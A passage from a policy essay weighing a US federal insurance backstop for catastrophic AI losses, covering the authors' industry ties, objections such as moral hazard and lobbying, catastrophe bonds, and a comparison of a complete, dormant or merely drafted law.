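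Several of these authors work for companies that could gain from a backstop. The 37 people listed on the July report include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though the report says that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. AIUC and the insurers could sell more cover if government took the largest losses, and developers might get protection they can't buy now. Trout now works for AIUC, but wrote the 2024 proposal as an independent researcher with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group.

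Fathom paid for the CSIS research, and one of its employees worked on the July report, so the two studies are not fully independent. Fathom is mainly interested in another of Allen's recommendations, licensed organizations that verify AI systems. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has no obvious commercial stake but studies how war games could help insurers price AI risk.

### The objections

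The nuclear law's $500 million limit was a guess, which shows the risk of writing terms without data. Allen proposes waiting for incident reports. Trout and colleagues reply that the data may always be out of date, because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Claims from last year's models would be a poor guide to next year's. Reports of small errors are also little help in estimating how often a model will fail everywhere at once.

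Incident reports could improve the definition of a covered failure within a year or two. But they are unlikely to establish the chance of a catastrophe soon enough to be useful, so waiting until the fee can be set reliably could mean waiting indefinitely. Congress could instead start with a low cap on what the government owes and set a date for revising the fee.

A backstop could also discourage private investors from taking the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but let a developer keep their money if a defined disaster happens. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and investors wanted a return of 10 to 14 percent, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The bonds' price would reflect how investors judged the danger. Few investors would buy such bonds from a developer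 that could get the same protection free from the government.

But $500 million is 1 percent of a $50 billion loss. Even the $3 billion to $5 billion that AI Frontiers estimates the market could reach within years would cover at most a tenth of it. Trout and colleagues add that investors know too little about the developers' systems to price the bonds well. The bonds and a backstop could coexist if the backstop covered only losses above what private investors could provide, and Congress could raise that threshold as the market grew, as it did for nuclear insurance.

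The objection about subsidizing risk is harder to answer. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. In a 2025 article, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' inspections and safety rules prevent more harm than the coverage causes. Trout thinks this is most likely if the law requires a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialist insurer, ideally one they own together. A captive insurer that covered only its owner would not meet the requirement.

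Some economists would also dispute that help after a disaster is wasteful. Shavell argues that after a large loss that affects many people at once, it often makes sense to move money from other public services to the victims. In Shavell's model, subsidizing claims after an accident can leave society better off, while subsidizing insurance beforehand cannot. This is a stronger argument against subsidized premiums than against an early law, because a backstop could charge its full expected cost in advance and still pay out only after an accident.

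Lobbying could strip even a well-designed bill of its risk-based fees and safety duties before it passed, leaving only the public money. If those provisions did pass, Coffee's account of how industries weaken laws once attention fades suggests that they would be lost later. Congress moved flood insurance premiums closer to the true cost of the risk in 2012, then reversed or slowed many of the increases in 2014 after homeowners protested. The terrorism insurance program has never charged insurers a federal premium at all.

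Congress could protect the conditions by making the government's promise depend on them. If coverage ended whenever the fee or the audits did, companies that wanted it would have to defend both. An independent agency could set the fee, so that companies would need a public vote in Congress to overturn it. Neither step would stop a determined majority from repealing the conditions, and neither would help if lobbyists got them cut from the original bill. Supporters of early action would then have to decide whether to back the bill at all, since a free backstop without safety duties could be worse than none.

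### Three ways to prepare the law

Congress could pass a complete backstop that takes effect at once. It could instead pass a dormant law that sets all the terms but provides no cover until a defined event occurs. Or a committee could draft a bill and keep it ready without a vote.

| | Complete backstop | Dormant law | Drafted bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the first disaster | Yes | Only if it covers the event that activates it | No |
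| Collects premiums beforehand | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Imposes safety duties beforehand | Yes | Only if those sections take effect early | No |
| Needs a vote of Congress now | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support it needs | Majorities in both chambers, the president and companies willing to pay | The same majorities and president, with less resistance over premiums | A committee, its staff and advice from insurers and regulators |

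A complete backstop is the only one of these that fully solves the Samaritan's dilemma, because developers would have to pay and take precautions before anyone needed help. It is also the hardest to pass. Deployers or developers would have to campaign for a law that charged them money, and none has publicly done so. Legislators who oppose a bailout would have to accept that the premiums and duties kept the backstop from being one. It might have the best chance of passing if Congress first made developers easier to sue, since companies facing large claims would have more reason to pay for protection.

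A dormant law would require less of companies now, but Congress would have to choose the activating event carefully. If a $10 billion AI loss activated the law and the law covered that loss, developers would in effect already have a free backstop. Allen argues that a contingent backstop costs nothing if it never pays, which is true of the budget, but companies could still take more risks because they were counting on it.

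If the law covered only later losses, the first victims would need separate relief. But when insurers next renewed their reinsurance, they would know what protection the law gave them. A minister's promise gave British insurers that assurance in December 1992, days before their reinsurance contracts expired.

Congress could instead write the law to take effect when private cover disappears, for example when the Treasury finds that most commercial policies exclude AI and that businesses cannot buy replacement cover. The earlier terrorism backstops also responded to a loss of cover. But insurers choose what to exclude, so they could trigger the program by refusing to cover AI. The law would have to require them to offer AI cover again once it took effect, as TRIA did for terrorism.

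Congress created a flood program in 1956 and an oil spill fund in 1986, but neither could pay out until Congress voted again, which it did only for the oil spill fund. A dormant AI law would be more useful if an official could activate it without another vote, though some members of Congress would object to giving up that decision.

Drafting a bill in advance needs the least support. A few interested members could ask committee staff to adapt the terrorism law, with help from the Treasury and state regulators. The Treasury could improve the draft by adding an AI-aided attack to its terrorism exercise, which already includes cyberattacks. To ask about accidental AI failures as well, the Treasury might need new authority from Congress.

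Drafting a bill before a disaster would save less time than it seems to. The White House had a terrorism insurance plan about five weeks after September 11, but Congress then argued for more than a year, mostly about lawsuits. The drafters of an AI bill would have to settle how far victims could sue developers, and nobody could hold the parties to that agreement after a disaster had changed what voters wanted. A draft would still give Congress an alternative to voting only for relief or liability, and drafters could write the definitions before one particular accident shaped them. Until Congress passed the bill, though, developers would pay no premiums and have no new safety duties, and they could still expect free help.
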